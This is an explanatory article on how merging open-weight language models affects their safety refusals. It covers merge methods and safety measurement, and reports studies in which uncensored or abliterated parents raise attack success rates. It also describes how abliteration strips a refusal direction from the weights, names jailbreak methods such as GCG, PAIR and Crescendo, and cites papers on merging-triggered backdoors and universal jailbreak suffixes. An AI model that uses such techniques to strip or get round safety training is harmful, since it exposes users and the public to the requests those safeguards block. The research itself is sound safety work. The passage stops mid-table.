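# Safety behavior of merged open-weight language models

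## How models are merged and how their safety is measured

Model merging makes a new language model by doing arithmetic on the weights of existing ones. Weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds to text. Merging depends on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Mistral AI's models among the families that merging researchers commonly use. Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, hosts these families and many derivatives of them.

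Developers often release a model in two forms. The pre-trained form has learned from a very large body of writing to continue text. The instruction-tuned form has been trained further to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful requests. Other people then fine-tune these models, which means training them further on smaller collections of text to improve them in areas such as medicine or coding. Each resulting model is called a fine-tune. A merge combines the weights of two or more such models, called its parents, into a new set of weights without any more training. The merged model can inherit skills from several parents, but it can also lose some of the safety behavior that one of them had.

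Merging is attractive because it needs neither the parents' training data nor heavy computation, as Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond*. They contrast it with an ensemble, which keeps all the models and combines their answers for every query. A merge leaves one model to store and run. That model is normally the same size as a single parent, so it takes no more computation to run. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) stresses this advantage for merging by addition and subtraction.

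The technical barrier is also low. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) presents MergeKit, an open-source program for merging language models that is designed to require no coding experience. The user writes a short configuration file in YAML, a plain-text format, naming the parents, the merge method and its settings. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), MergeKit then loads the parents, matches their blocks of weights by name and applies the chosen method. Because MergeKit holds in memory only the blocks that each operation needs, it can run on a laptop without a graphics processor. The configuration files are easy to share, so one user can start from another's file.

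Goddard and colleagues demonstrated the tool on Meditron-7B, a medical fine-tune of Llama 2, and the general-purpose Llama-2-7B chat model. A merge of the two beat both on questions from the US medical licensing exam, scoring 39.20 against 38.40 for Meditron and 35.90 for the chat model. It also beat both on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scoring 47.97 against 33.06 for Meditron and 46.37 for the chat model. None of the six benchmarks in the comparison, three medical and three general, measured whether the merge still refused the requests that the chat model refused.

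### Task vectors and the general formula

Most merge methods work with the changes that fine-tuning made, and leave the rest of the weights alone. Write θ for the full list of a model's weights. The task vector of parent *i* is its weights minus those of a reference model:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{ref}}$$

A merge adds these changes back to the reference model. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, give the general form:

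$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\, f(\tau_i)$$

Here λ is the merge coefficient, which scales each parent's change. A λ of 0 leaves a parent out, and a λ of 1 adds its whole change. The function *f* is the processing the method applies to the task vectors before merging them. Without this processing, the method is task arithmetic.

The subtraction only makes sense if weight number 5,000 does the same job in every model. Parents therefore need the same architecture, and in practice they need a common ancestor as well. Two networks trained from scratch can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them then mixes unrelated parts. Fine-tunes of one pre-trained model keep the order they inherited. They also stay close together. Song and Zheng give a bound on the damage: the loss (the error that training tries to reduce)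 of a half-and-half average exceeds the mean loss of its two parents by at most

$$\frac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

where *L* measures how sharply the loss surface can curve. Halving the distance between the parents cuts the bound to a quarter. The bound concerns whatever loss one chooses to measure, though, and a small rise in average error on ordinary text does not guarantee that refusals survive.

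The choice of reference model matters for safety, because it decides where the safety training sits in the formula. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, measure task vectors from the pre-trained model. With that choice, safety training is part of the chat model's task vector, and an equal average with a parent that never had it keeps the change at half strength. Ma and colleagues measure from the instruction-tuned model, so that the safety training is already in the starting weights. Even then the merge may subtract some of it. Suppose a specialist descends directly from the pre-trained model and never went through instruction tuning. Its task vector is

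$$\theta_{\text{spec}}-\theta_{\text{ref}} = (\theta_{\text{spec}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}) - (\theta_{\text{ref}}-\theta_{\text{pre}})$$

or, in words, what the specialist learned minus everything that instruction tuning added. Adding λ times this vector removes a fraction λ of the instruction tuning, safety included. The algebra cannot tell anyone how a model with half of its safety training will behave, since a network's behavior does not change in proportion to its weights. That takes experiments.

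### Four common methods

**Linear averaging** takes the mean or weighted mean of the parents' weights. Setting every λ to 1/*n* in the general formula, with no processing, gives the plain average of *n* parents because the reference weights cancel.

**SLERP**, short for spherical linear interpolation, blends exactly two parents along an arc instead of a straight line:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}}=s_A\,\theta_A+s_B\,\theta_B,\qquad s_A=\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega},\qquad s_B=\frac{\sin(\alpha\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}$$

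Ω is the angle between the two lists of weights, treated as arrows from the origin, and α runs from 0 (all parent A) to 1 (all parent B). SLERP is meant to preserve the arrow's length. If two arrows of length 1 are at right angles, the midpoint of the straight line between them has length 0.71, while the midpoint of the arc has length 1. Song and Zheng report that practitioners mostly apply SLERP layer by layer. For closely related models, the angle is small and the arc almost coincides with the line. This fits Goddard and colleagues' results, in which linear and SLERP merges of Meditron differed by less than half a point on all six benchmarks.

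**TIES** (trim, elect sign and merge) deals with interference between parents. Yadav and colleagues identified two sources of it. Many of the changes in a task vector are small and do little, yet they dilute another parent's important change when a method averages them together. And two parents may push the same weight in opposite directions. TIES has three steps:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest values by size and set the rest to zero.
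2. Elect signs. For each weight, add up the surviving values across the parents and take the sign of the total.
3. Merge. For each weight, average only the nonzero values that have the elected sign. Multiply the result by λ and add it to the reference model.

The second step weighs changes by size, so one large negative change can outweigh several small positive ones, although Song and Zheng describe it as a majority vote. Yadav and colleagues' default recipe keeps the largest 20% of changes and sets λ to 1. They chose 20% after finding, across eleven tasks, that a model with only those changes performed about as well as one with all its fine-tuning changes.

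**DARE** (drop and rescale), from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, thins out task vectors at random. It sets each value to zero with probability *p* and divides the survivors by 1 − *p*. A value δ thus becomes δ/(1 − *p*) with probability 1 − *p* and 0 otherwise, and its expected value is

$$(1-p)\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-p} + p\cdot 0 = \delta$$

At *p* = 0.9, DARE keeps only a tenth of the changes and makes each ten times as large. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% and sometimes 99% of the changes with little loss on the skills they tested. Without the rescaling, dropping 30% or 40% did noticeable harm. Ordinary fine-tuning usually moves a weight by no more than 0.002, but continued pre-training on a large body of text can move one by about 0.03. DARE stops working when the changes are that large. DARE only prepares the task vectors, so a second method has to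 combine them. In a merge recipe, "DARE-TIES" means that TIES combines them.

MergeKit also offers a "passthrough" method, which copies whole layers from several parents and stacks them into a model of unusual size. Hobbyists call the results frankenmerges, and Goliath-120b is a well-known example.

### A worked example

This example uses a model with four weights and two parents, A and B, fine-tuned from the same reference model. The weight changes are far larger than real ones to keep the arithmetic readable. Linear averaging gives each parent a λ of 0.5. TIES keeps three out of four values, far more than the default, and uses λ = 1. DARE uses *p* = 0.5, followed by task arithmetic with a λ of 0.5 for each parent. The positions it drops come from one imagined random draw.

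| Step | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10 | 20 | −10 | 5 |
| Task vector A | 6 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Task vector B | 2 | 5 | −8 | 1 |
| **Linear:** half the sum of A and B | 4 | 2 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Linear: merged weights | 14 | 22 | −12 | 6.5 |
| **TIES:** A after trimming | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| TIES: B after trimming | 2 | 5 | −8 | 0 |
| TIES: sum | 8 | 5 | −4 | 2 |
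| TIES: elected sign | + | + | − | + |
| TIES: mean of agreeing values | 4 | 5 | −8 | 2 |
| TIES: merged weights | 14 | 25 | −18 | 7 |
| **DARE:** A after dropping | 0 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| DARE: A rescaled (× 2) | 0 | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| DARE: B after dropping | 2 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| DARE: B rescaled (× 2) | 4 | 0 | −16 | 0 |
| DARE: half the sum | 2 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| DARE: merged weights | 12 | 19 | −14 | 5 |

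The third weight is the most informative because the parents disagree there. Under linear averaging, their changes nearly cancel and the weight moves by −2. TIES keeps only B's change, which is larger, and moves the weight by the full −8. Part of that contrast comes from the settings, since TIES with λ = 0.5 would move the weight by −4. DARE moves it by −4 in this draw. Other draws would have given 0, 4 or −8. All four outcomes are equally likely, and they average to −2, the linear result. SLERP at α = 0.5 would produce merged weights of about 14.3, 22.5, −12.3 and 6.6, close to the plain average.

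If someone had altered B to refuse less, and the third weight mattered for refusal, these differences could show in the merged model's behavior. The rules depend on the size, sign or position of a change, or on chance, and none of them accounts for the change's effect on refusal. Their designers aimed to preserve skills.

### Safety training and the parents that lack it

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. A refusal may be a flat "I can't help with that", or it may give general information and leave out the dangerous part. This behavior depends on the same weights as the model's other abilities, so any change to the weights may disturb it.

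Merges can combine several kinds of parent model. Ordinary specialist fine-tunes are trained for a skill, and their makers may not have intended to affect refusal. Uncensored models are ones that someone deliberately changed, by any technique, to refuse less. Abliterated models are uncensored models whose makers removed from the weights a direction associated with refusal, a single pattern in the model's internal activity that earlier research had linked to the behavior. Ma and colleagues designed their experiments around the distinction between ordinary and uncensored parents, merging instruction-tuned models with a harmless mathematics fine-tune in some cases and with a public uncensored or abliterated model in others.

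The labels describe intentions, but a specialist model can be unsafe unintentionally. *SoSBench* (2025), a test of safety in six scientific fields, included six specialist models and found that they often lacked the safety training to prevent misuse. It proposes two explanations. One is that continued training on specialist text can erode a model's existing safety training, as with the biomedical model BioMistral. The other is that some specialists, such as Med-LLaMA, start from a model without safety training and receive too little of it afterwards. Both explanations are conjectures about finished models, and the paper includes no experiment that separates the two causes. In either case, the word "medical" in a potential parent model's name is not evidence that it refuses harmful requests well.

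### Measuring safety

To measure safety, researchers give a model a list of harmful requests and count the harmful answers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. Some studies instead report an alignment score, the share of answers that a classifier marks safe, so higher is safer. If a model gives 80 harmful answers to 400 requests, its ASR is 0.20. Its alignment score on the same answers is 0.80 if the same judge marks every answer either safe or unsafe. Subtracting one measure from 1 does not give the other across studies that use different requests and judges.

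How a test poses its requests matters at least as much as which requests it includes. A static test puts each request to the model once, in fixed wording. Ma and colleagues ran a static test with 400 requests from HarmBench, a public collection. An adversarial test alters the requests to get past refusal, for instance by rewording them or wrapping them in a template such as a piece of role-play. An adaptive test also adjusts its requests to the model under test. Ma and colleagues name three adaptive attacks. GCG uses the target model's gradients to search for text that makes a request succeed, PAIR uses a second language model to revise the request repeatedly, and Crescendo works up to the harmful request over several turns of conversation. They don't class their own template attack as adaptive, because it tries the same six public templates on each request for every model.

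Results from different kinds of tests are hard to compare. An attack with six tries succeeds if any one of them works. If each try had a 10% chance of success and the tries were independent, the ASR would be 47%, compared with 10% for a single try on the same model. Real tries are not independent, so the actual increase is smaller. Adaptive attacks also take a lot of computation, so samples are small; Ma and colleagues ran GCG on 50 of the 400 requests. For a model with a true ASR of 20%, chance alone can move the result by about 11 percentage points either way in a sample of 50, compared with about 4 points in a sample of 400.

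Researchers have too many answers to read by hand, often thousands, so they use classifiers, which are language models that label each answer safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is a common one. In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues used it in an early study of merging and safety to label answers to a fixed set of requests. HarmBench has its own classifier. Ma and colleagues used both classifiers and counted an attack as successful only when both labeled the answer unsafe.

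They also checked the judges against 100 answers they had labeled themselves, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The HarmBench classifier scored 0.78, Llama Guard 0.42, and the two-judge rule 0.66, so the stricter two-judge rule matched the human labels less well than the HarmBench classifier alone. Llama Guard also marked many more answers unsafe, and an ASR based on it was 10 to 40 points higher. The sample was small, and the people who labeled it had also designed the test. Still, a gap of that size means that two studies can report very different ASRs for the same merge just because they used different judges.

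A failed merge may produce nonsense or refuse every request. Neither counts as a harmful answer, so a broken model can have a very low ASR. Ma and colleagues therefore report a capability score beside every safety score, mainly the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A lower ASR counts in a merge's favor only if the model can still solve such problems.

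## Controlled experiments on what merges inherit from their parents

Merges were already common on Hugging Face when researchers began to test their safety. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) asked whether a merge keeps the refusals of its safest parent, which to their knowledge nobody had measured. They tested the parents, merged them, and ran the same test on the merges.

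### The first study

Hammoud and colleagues paired Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, with MAmmoTH-2-7B, a model specialized in science and mathematics. They also paired Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another general chat model, with OpenBioLLM-8B, which is specialized in biomedicine. Each model answered 1,733 harmful requests from the test portion of the public BeaverTails-30K collection. The test was static, and the alignment scores below are based on Llama Guard 2's labels.

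They made the ordinary merges with TIES, DARE-TIES and SLERP. For each method they tried a grid of settings and reported the one with the highest accuracy in the specialist's field, so even these merges' settings were chosen without regard to safety.

| Model | Mistral + MAmmoTH: alignment | Accuracy (science) | Llama + OpenBioLLM: alignment | Accuracy (biology) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General parent | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
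| Specialist parent | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| TIES merge | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 72.9 | 53.3 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| SLERP merge | 75.1 | 53.7 | 82.3 | 74.1 |

All six merges were more accurate than both of their parents but less safe than the general parent, so accuracy scores alone would not show the drop in safety.

The Mistral-MAmmoTH merges scored three to six points below the midpoint of their parents' alignment scores (78.2), while the Llama-OpenBioLLM merges scored nine to sixteen points above theirs (73.1). With TIES, the Mistral merge fell 70% of the way from the safer parent's score to the less safe parent's, while the Llama merge fell 17% of the way across a much wider gap. The search could settle on different coefficients for the two pairs, which may explain part of the contrast. The ranking of the methods also differed between pairs, with SLERP giving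 the safest Mistral merge and the least safe Llama merge.

### Tuning the weights for accuracy alone

Choosing merge coefficients by hand is slow, so Hammoud and colleagues also tried two automatic methods. EvoMM, an evolutionary search, samples a batch of coefficients at random, builds and scores a merge from each, then samples again near the best ones and repeats. LM-Cocktail works in one pass, measuring how well each parent predicts the answers to a few questions and giving the better parents more weight in an average. In the accuracy-only version, both methods tuned the coefficients on questions and answers that the specialist models had generated in their own fields, with no harmful requests included.

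The EvoMM merges of Mistral and MAmmoTH scored 61.6 with TIES and 60.6 with DARE-TIES, both lower than MAmmoTH's 64.8. The drop was much larger in an experiment with three parents: Mistral (91.6), the mathematics model WizardMath (80.0) and MAmmoTH (65.0). The parents' scores shift by a few tenths between experiments. Ordinary merges of the three scored 76.5 with TIES and 72.8 with DARE-TIES, but after accuracy-only tuning they scored 49.1 and 48.3, about sixteen points below the least safe parent. With 1,733 requests, chance moves a score by only about two points. Broken output cannot explain the result, because it would have raised the score.

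A merge can apparently be less safe than its parents even without unusual coefficients. LM-Cocktail only computes weighted averages, with positive coefficients that add up to 1, so the merged model's parameters lie between those of its parents. Its three-parent merge still scored 62.3, less than three points below MAmmoTH, though that gap is close to what chance could produce.

The three-parent TIES merge lost safety without gaining skill from the tuning. Its score fell from 59.2 to 56.2 on ARC, a set of science questions, and from 74.8 to 73.2 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

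A side experiment suggests that the generated questions were part of the cause. For the Llama and OpenBioLLM pair, accuracy-only tuning with TIES lowered the alignment score from 89.3 to 79.8. Hammoud and colleagues then replaced the generated questions with real ones from the validation sets of biology and medical benchmarks. The score rose to 89.7 and accuracy improved by 0.6 points, although the tuning data still contained no harmful requests. They tested only one pair and one method, so the result may not hold for the three-parent merges. But it means that the very low scores were due to poor tuning data as well as a search that ignored safety. Their own remedy was to add refusals to the tuning data.

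### The specialists were already unsafe

The 2024 study, subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, found that a misaligned model compromises the aligned models it is merged with. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) describe it correctly in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. However, the study is easy to misremember as showing that merging makes safe models unsafe. Ma and colleagues, for instance, summarize it as showing that merging "skill models" into an aligned model degrades its safety, but leave out that MAmmoTH and OpenBioLLM scored 64.8 and 48.3 before merging.

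If merging itself destroyed refusals, choosing the parent models carefully would not help. Hammoud and colleagues did not test a merge in which every parent was safe, so their results cannot show whether merging has this effect.

Two papers on attacks include such a condition as a baseline, measuring how the merges behaved before any attack. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports results for ten merges, one for each pair of five task specialists fine-tuned from safety-trained models. With no attack, the average ASR stayed near zero on AdvBench, a list of bluntly worded harmful requests. AdvBench is an easy test for any model that refuses at all, so it could miss a mild loss of safety.

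*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar comparison on HarmBench. Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.25% for safety on its own and 73.75% after it was merged with a coding specialist and a multilingual specialist. Both checks are side results, and neither tested for subtle damage, but they make it hard to argue that merging by itself removes refusals.

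### 120 merges with a harmless or an uncensored parent

In August 2026 Ma and colleagues published SkillSafe-Bench, a controlled comparison that had been missing from earlier work. They merged each reference model with either a harmless parent or an uncensored one and kept everything else fixed. The reference models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The harmless parent was a mathematics fine-tune they trained with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of extra weights and then folds them into the model. The uncensored parent was a public abliterated model. They merged each pair using four methods (task arithmetic, linear averaging, TIES and DARE-TIES) and five merge coefficients, which gave 3 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 120 merges.

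Every merge faced the static HarmBench test under the two-judge rule. The table gives the resulting ASR, averaged here over the four methods.

| Reference model (ASR alone) | Added parent | λ = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (0.20) | Mathematics | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Qwen (0.20) | Uncensored | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Llama (0.17) | Mathematics | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
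| Llama (0.17) | Uncensored | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Mistral (0.48) | Mathematics | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Mistral (0.48) | Uncensored | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

On Qwen and Llama, adding the uncensored model raised the attack success rate at every step, to about three times its starting value, while adding the mathematics model did not raise it. The uncensored merges still worked as language models. At λ = 0.6, the task-arithmetic merge with Qwen solved 80% of the GSM8K problems, the same share as Qwen alone.

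With Mistral, by contrast, the harmless mathematics parent did as much damage as the uncensored one. Ma and colleagues conclude that a reference model with weak safety training loses some of it in any merge, while one with strong training tolerates a harmless parent, but one weakly trained model is little evidence for a general rule. Whether a parent counts as safe also depends on the test. A variant of Mistral's 7B chat model was the safe parent in the 2024 study, where 91.5% of its answers were marked safe. Ma and colleagues tested a later version with other requests and stricter judges, and nearly half of the requests got a harmful answer.

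The right-hand column roughly shows how each parent behaves without merging, because task arithmetic with a single added parent at λ = 1 reproduces that parent. The columns to its left show diluted versions of the parent. Mistral's mathematics fine-tune had an ASR of about 0.65 on its own, so fine-tuning had weakened refusal before any merge, and the merges inherited that weakness.

Adding only part of a weight change protects safety more in some models than in others. In Mistral, adding 40% of the mathematics change caused about four fifths of the safety loss seen at λ = 1. Adding 40% of the uncensored change to Llama caused only a fifth of the full loss, and the largest single increase came between λ = 0.8 and λ = 1.

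The same question arises when someone blends a chat model with its pre-trained form, which has had no safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports such blends for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell as the share of pre-trained weights rose, then leveled off near the pre-trained model's score, at roughly 43–60%. Scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed, with Qwen staying between 60% and 62%. The paper argues that any such blend is "inherently at least as safe" as the pre-trained model. Its measurements are consistent with that claim, but averaging weights does not guarantee it, since Hammoud and colleagues' three-parent merges were less safe than every parent.

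#### An apparent gain in safety

Qwen and Llama scored as safer after the mathematics merges, with Qwen's ASR falling by half. Ma and colleagues concluded that the gain is largely an artifact of scoring.

Most of it came from HarmBench's copyright requests, which ask a model to reproduce protected text. HarmBench normally scores the answers with a program that counts a success only if the model reproduced the text nearly word for word. Ma and colleagues instead used the same two classifiers as for everything else, which marked 21% of the copyright answers as harmful. When they rescored the answers from the reference models and the mathematics merges with HarmBench's program, it flagged none. A classifier treats a failed attempt to recite a song as harmful, even though the model has not reproduced the lyrics.

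The artifact cannot explain the uncensored parent's effect on Qwen, because the ASR rose by 41 points and copyright requests made up only about a quarter of Ma and colleagues' random subsample (13 of 50). Mistral's rise of 16 or 17 points with the mathematics parent is small enough that a change in copyright answers could have contributed.

Three more reference models, which Ma and colleagues tested only at λ = 0.6, provide some independent evidence. With the mathematics parent, the ASR rose from 0.08 to 0.14 on Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.12 to 0.14 on Phi-4-mini, and stayed at 0.02 on Gemma-2-9B. With an uncensored parent, it rose to 0.28, 0.42 and 0.14, respectively. The uncensored parent therefore raised the ASR on all six reference models, though by widely varying amounts.

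#### Four methods with nearly the same result

The four merging methods differed by at most 0.035 in ASR when the reference model, added parent and coefficient were the same. Ma and colleagues infer that the effect comes from the task vector and that the merging algorithm hardly matters.

That inference goes further than the design allows, because each of the 120 merges contains only one task vector. If linear averaging gives the added parent a weight of λ and the reference model the rest, then

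$$(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{added}} = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{added}}-\theta_{\text{ref}})$$

and linear averaging is the same calculation as task arithmetic. The two methods' scores are indeed almost identical. A lone task vector also leaves TIES no conflicting signs to settle. What remains is the trimming in TIES and the random dropping in DARE, which a task vector usually tolerates well. The grid supports a narrower statement: when someone adds one parent to a safety-trained model, the choice among these four methods matters far less than the choice of parent and coefficient.

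#### Other parents for the same reference model

Ma and colleagues also merged several other models into Qwen2.5-7B, using task arithmetic at λ = 0.6. Qwen's own ASR was 0.20. Merging in a coding fine-tune gave an ASR of 0.24, a difference that could be due to chance with 400 requests. Merging in a fine-tune on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers with no harmful intent, gave 0.28. A well-trained reference model can therefore also lose a little safety, even when the other parent is benign.

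Among the public uncensored models, a parent's own behavior predicted the merge's safety better than its label did. One model, uncensored by further training instead of abliteration, had an ASR of 0.63 alone, and its merge had an ASR of 0.47. An abliterated model from another maker scored 0.68 alone and 0.62 when merged. An earlier version of that second model also had "abliterated" in its name, but its abliteration had removed very little. Its ASR alone was 0.21, practically the same as Qwen's, and adding it did not weaken the merge. A static test of each parent takes minutes, and here it would have identified both dangerous models and cleared the harmless one.

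### Treating safety as one more specialty

The experiments so far test whether a chat model's refusals persist after it is merged with another model. Another approach is to train one parent specifically to refuse and merge it with the others, in the hope that its refusals carry over as a mathematics skill would.

*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* added a safety specialist to the coding and multilingual merge described above. The specialist scored 100% on HarmBench. Adding it raised the merge's score from 73.75% to 83.33%, well under half of the possible gain, and lowered its coding score from 78.3 to 71.6. The example needs some caution because the safety specialist is also the paper's attack model, which was designed to look safe on its own.

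He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*, tried the approach on a much larger scale. They started from eight models, the pre-trained and instruction-tuned forms of two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights. From each they trained five specialists, in instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety, and then combined the five with eight merging methods. They trained the safety specialists on two datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, with almost 350,000 examples in total. Three of the four safety tests counted refusals of harmful requests, including a large set of role-play prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. The fourth, XSTest, checks whether a model also refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

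The five-way merges by He and colleagues would be the best available evidence on how well safety survives such a merge, but the published tables average safety with the other four domains. They divide the merge's score in each domain by the matching specialist's score, then average the five ratios. By this measure, the methods consistently recovered more than 90% on the larger pre-trained models, and the best methods reached about 80% on the smaller ones. An average of 90% could mean 90% in every domain, or 100% in four of them and 50% in safety. Since He and colleagues released all 40 specialists, other researchers could rebuild the merges and score safety separately.

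### Two safety skills in one merge

Choudhary and colleagues merged two models that had both learned a safety skill. In their July 2026 experiment, they fine-tuned both parents from the reference model Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google.

One parent learned to predict the harmfulness grades, from 0 to 3, of medical prompts in the CARES dataset. The other learned to refuse harmful requests by training on WildJailbreak, whose adversarial prompts disguise them. The researchers merged the two at equal weight with four methods, then measured how often the merged models graded prompts correctly, refused jailbreak prompts, and did not refuse harmless ones.

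| Model | Correct harm grade (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless prompts not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Parent trained to grade | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Parent trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP merge | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

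The merges' refusal behavior stayed almost intact, at 81–85%, but they lost the ability to grade how harmful a prompt was. The best merge graded only 12.9% of prompts correctly, while guessing among four equally common grades would get 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that the merges were mostly not producing grades at all.

The right-hand column lists how often each model refused harmless prompts, which ASR does not measure. The reference model refused about 7% of them. The merges refused between 19% and 27%, and the DARE-TIES merge refused slightly more than either parent. These merges do well by the usual count of harmful answers, but they may also refuse ordinary medical questions.

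The result also complicates the lesson of the 2024 study. The grading parent barely diluted the other parent's refusals, even though it refused only 0.8% of jailbreak prompts itself. Unlike MAmmoTH and OpenBioLLM, it had a small task vector and had probably learned to answer with a grade, which counts as "not refused" without being harmful. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the outcome mainly to the difference in task vector size, because the refusing parent's weights had moved four to five times as far in every layer.

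That difference could have come from the amount of training data, since the refusing parent was trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading parent on about 9,000. So they trained a new refusing parent on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges.

| Model (equal training data) | Correct harm grade (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless prompts not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent trained to refuse | 0.4 | 77.0 | 69.1 |
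| Linear merge | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |
| SLERP merge | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |
| TIES merge | 0.4 | 69.2 | 79.1 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 20.0 | 29.2 | 92.4 |

Grading did not recover, so excess refusal data was not the whole cause. Refusal also got worse. The new refusing parent was weaker on its own, at 77.0% compared with 88.0% for the original, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of its smaller task vector from the effect of its weaker refusal. Choudhary and colleagues suggest separating the two by merging the original parents after scaling their task vectors to the same length.

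The rerun also shows that the merging method can matter. With the same two parents at the same weights, TIES kept 69.2% of refusals and DARE-TIES kept 29.2%, a gap of 40 points. The four methods in SkillSafe-Bench differed by at most 3.5 points. In the Gemma merges, two task vectors make competing changes to the same weights, so the rules for trimming, dropping and electing signs can substantially change the result. Most published recipes with several parents are closer to this case than to adding a single parent.

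### How far the experiments reach

These studies can identify the cause of a difference in ASR and measure its effect. Qwen's ASR is 0.09 with one added parent and 0.47 with another, at the same coefficient and under the same judges, so the parent accounts for the difference. At full strength, the uncensored parent changed ASR for Qwen and Llama by about 40 points, whereas changing the merge method for a single added parent changed it by less than four.

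The estimates are more reliable for the specific models tested than for the categories those models represent. The "mathematics specialist" in SkillSafe-Bench is one LoRA recipe, and a different recipe might have harmed Mistral less. He et al. did not repeat their runs because of the computing required, so they could not report how much results vary between runs. The refusal counts in the Gemma study come from a single model with one billion parameters. The largest model in the experiments that state sizes has 14 billion parameters, and hobbyists merge models several times that size.

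Another gap is in the merge recipes these experiments tested. Ma and colleagues tested settings on a regular grid, Choudhary and colleagues used only equal weights, and Hammoud and colleagues kept the grid setting with the highest accuracy. People who publish merges may follow no grid and may combine many more parents, including models that are already merges.

Hammoud and colleagues tested one such model, mistral-megamerge-dare-7b, which combined seven public models with DARE and had more than 3,000 downloads by June 2024. Its parents' alignment scores ranged from 61.8 to 93.0, with three above 90, but the merge scored 53.0. They chose this model as an illustration, so the result doesn't indicate how common such cases are. It does show that a merge not designed by safety researchers can be less safe than all of its parents.

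## Why some parents weaken refusal and others do not

With the same Qwen model and the same merge coefficient, a mathematics parent left refusals intact, while an abliterated parent more than doubled the attack success rate. The two task vectors must differ in some way that affects refusal, and anyone can inspect them without running either model. Researchers have therefore examined the direction and size of a parent's weight changes. The reference model may also matter, through its relation to the parent and the strength of its own safety training.

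### The direction of the change

The idea that refusal has a direction comes from earlier work on single models, for which Ma and colleagues cite two 2024 papers. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends on roughly one direction in a model's internal activity. Wei and colleagues found that the weights responsible for safety are few and largely separate from those behind useful skills. If both findings carry over to merging, a parent should weaken refusal only when its task vector runs along the directions that refusal depends on.

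To find those directions, Ma and colleagues subtracted a public abliterated version of each reference model from the model itself:

$$\tau_{\text{safe}}=\theta_{\text{ref}}-\theta_{\text{abliterated}}$$

In its simplest form, abliteration takes a refusal direction *r*, written as a unit-length column vector, and replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* − *rr*ᵀ*W*. The difference is *rr*ᵀ*W*, whose columns are all multiples of *r*. Real differences deviate slightly from this pattern, so Ma and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the change lies along each. They kept the top few directions in every layer, eight in their main experiments, as the safety subspace.

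The overlap of a parent with the safety subspace is the share of its task vector that lies inside, measured by squared length:

$$\text{overlap}(\tau)=\frac{\lVert UU^{\top}\tau\rVert^2}{\lVert\tau\rVert^2}$$

The columns of *U* are the directions that Ma and colleagues kept, and multiplying by *UU*ᵀ projects the task vector onto the subspace they span. For example, in a model with two weights and one safety direction, *u* = (0.8, 0.6), the task vector (5, 0) has a component along *u* of 5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 4. The part inside the subspace is 4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.2, 2.4), whose squared length is 16. The whole vector has a squared length of 25, so the overlap is 16/25 = 0.64.

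| Task vector | Amount along *u* | Part inside the subspace | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
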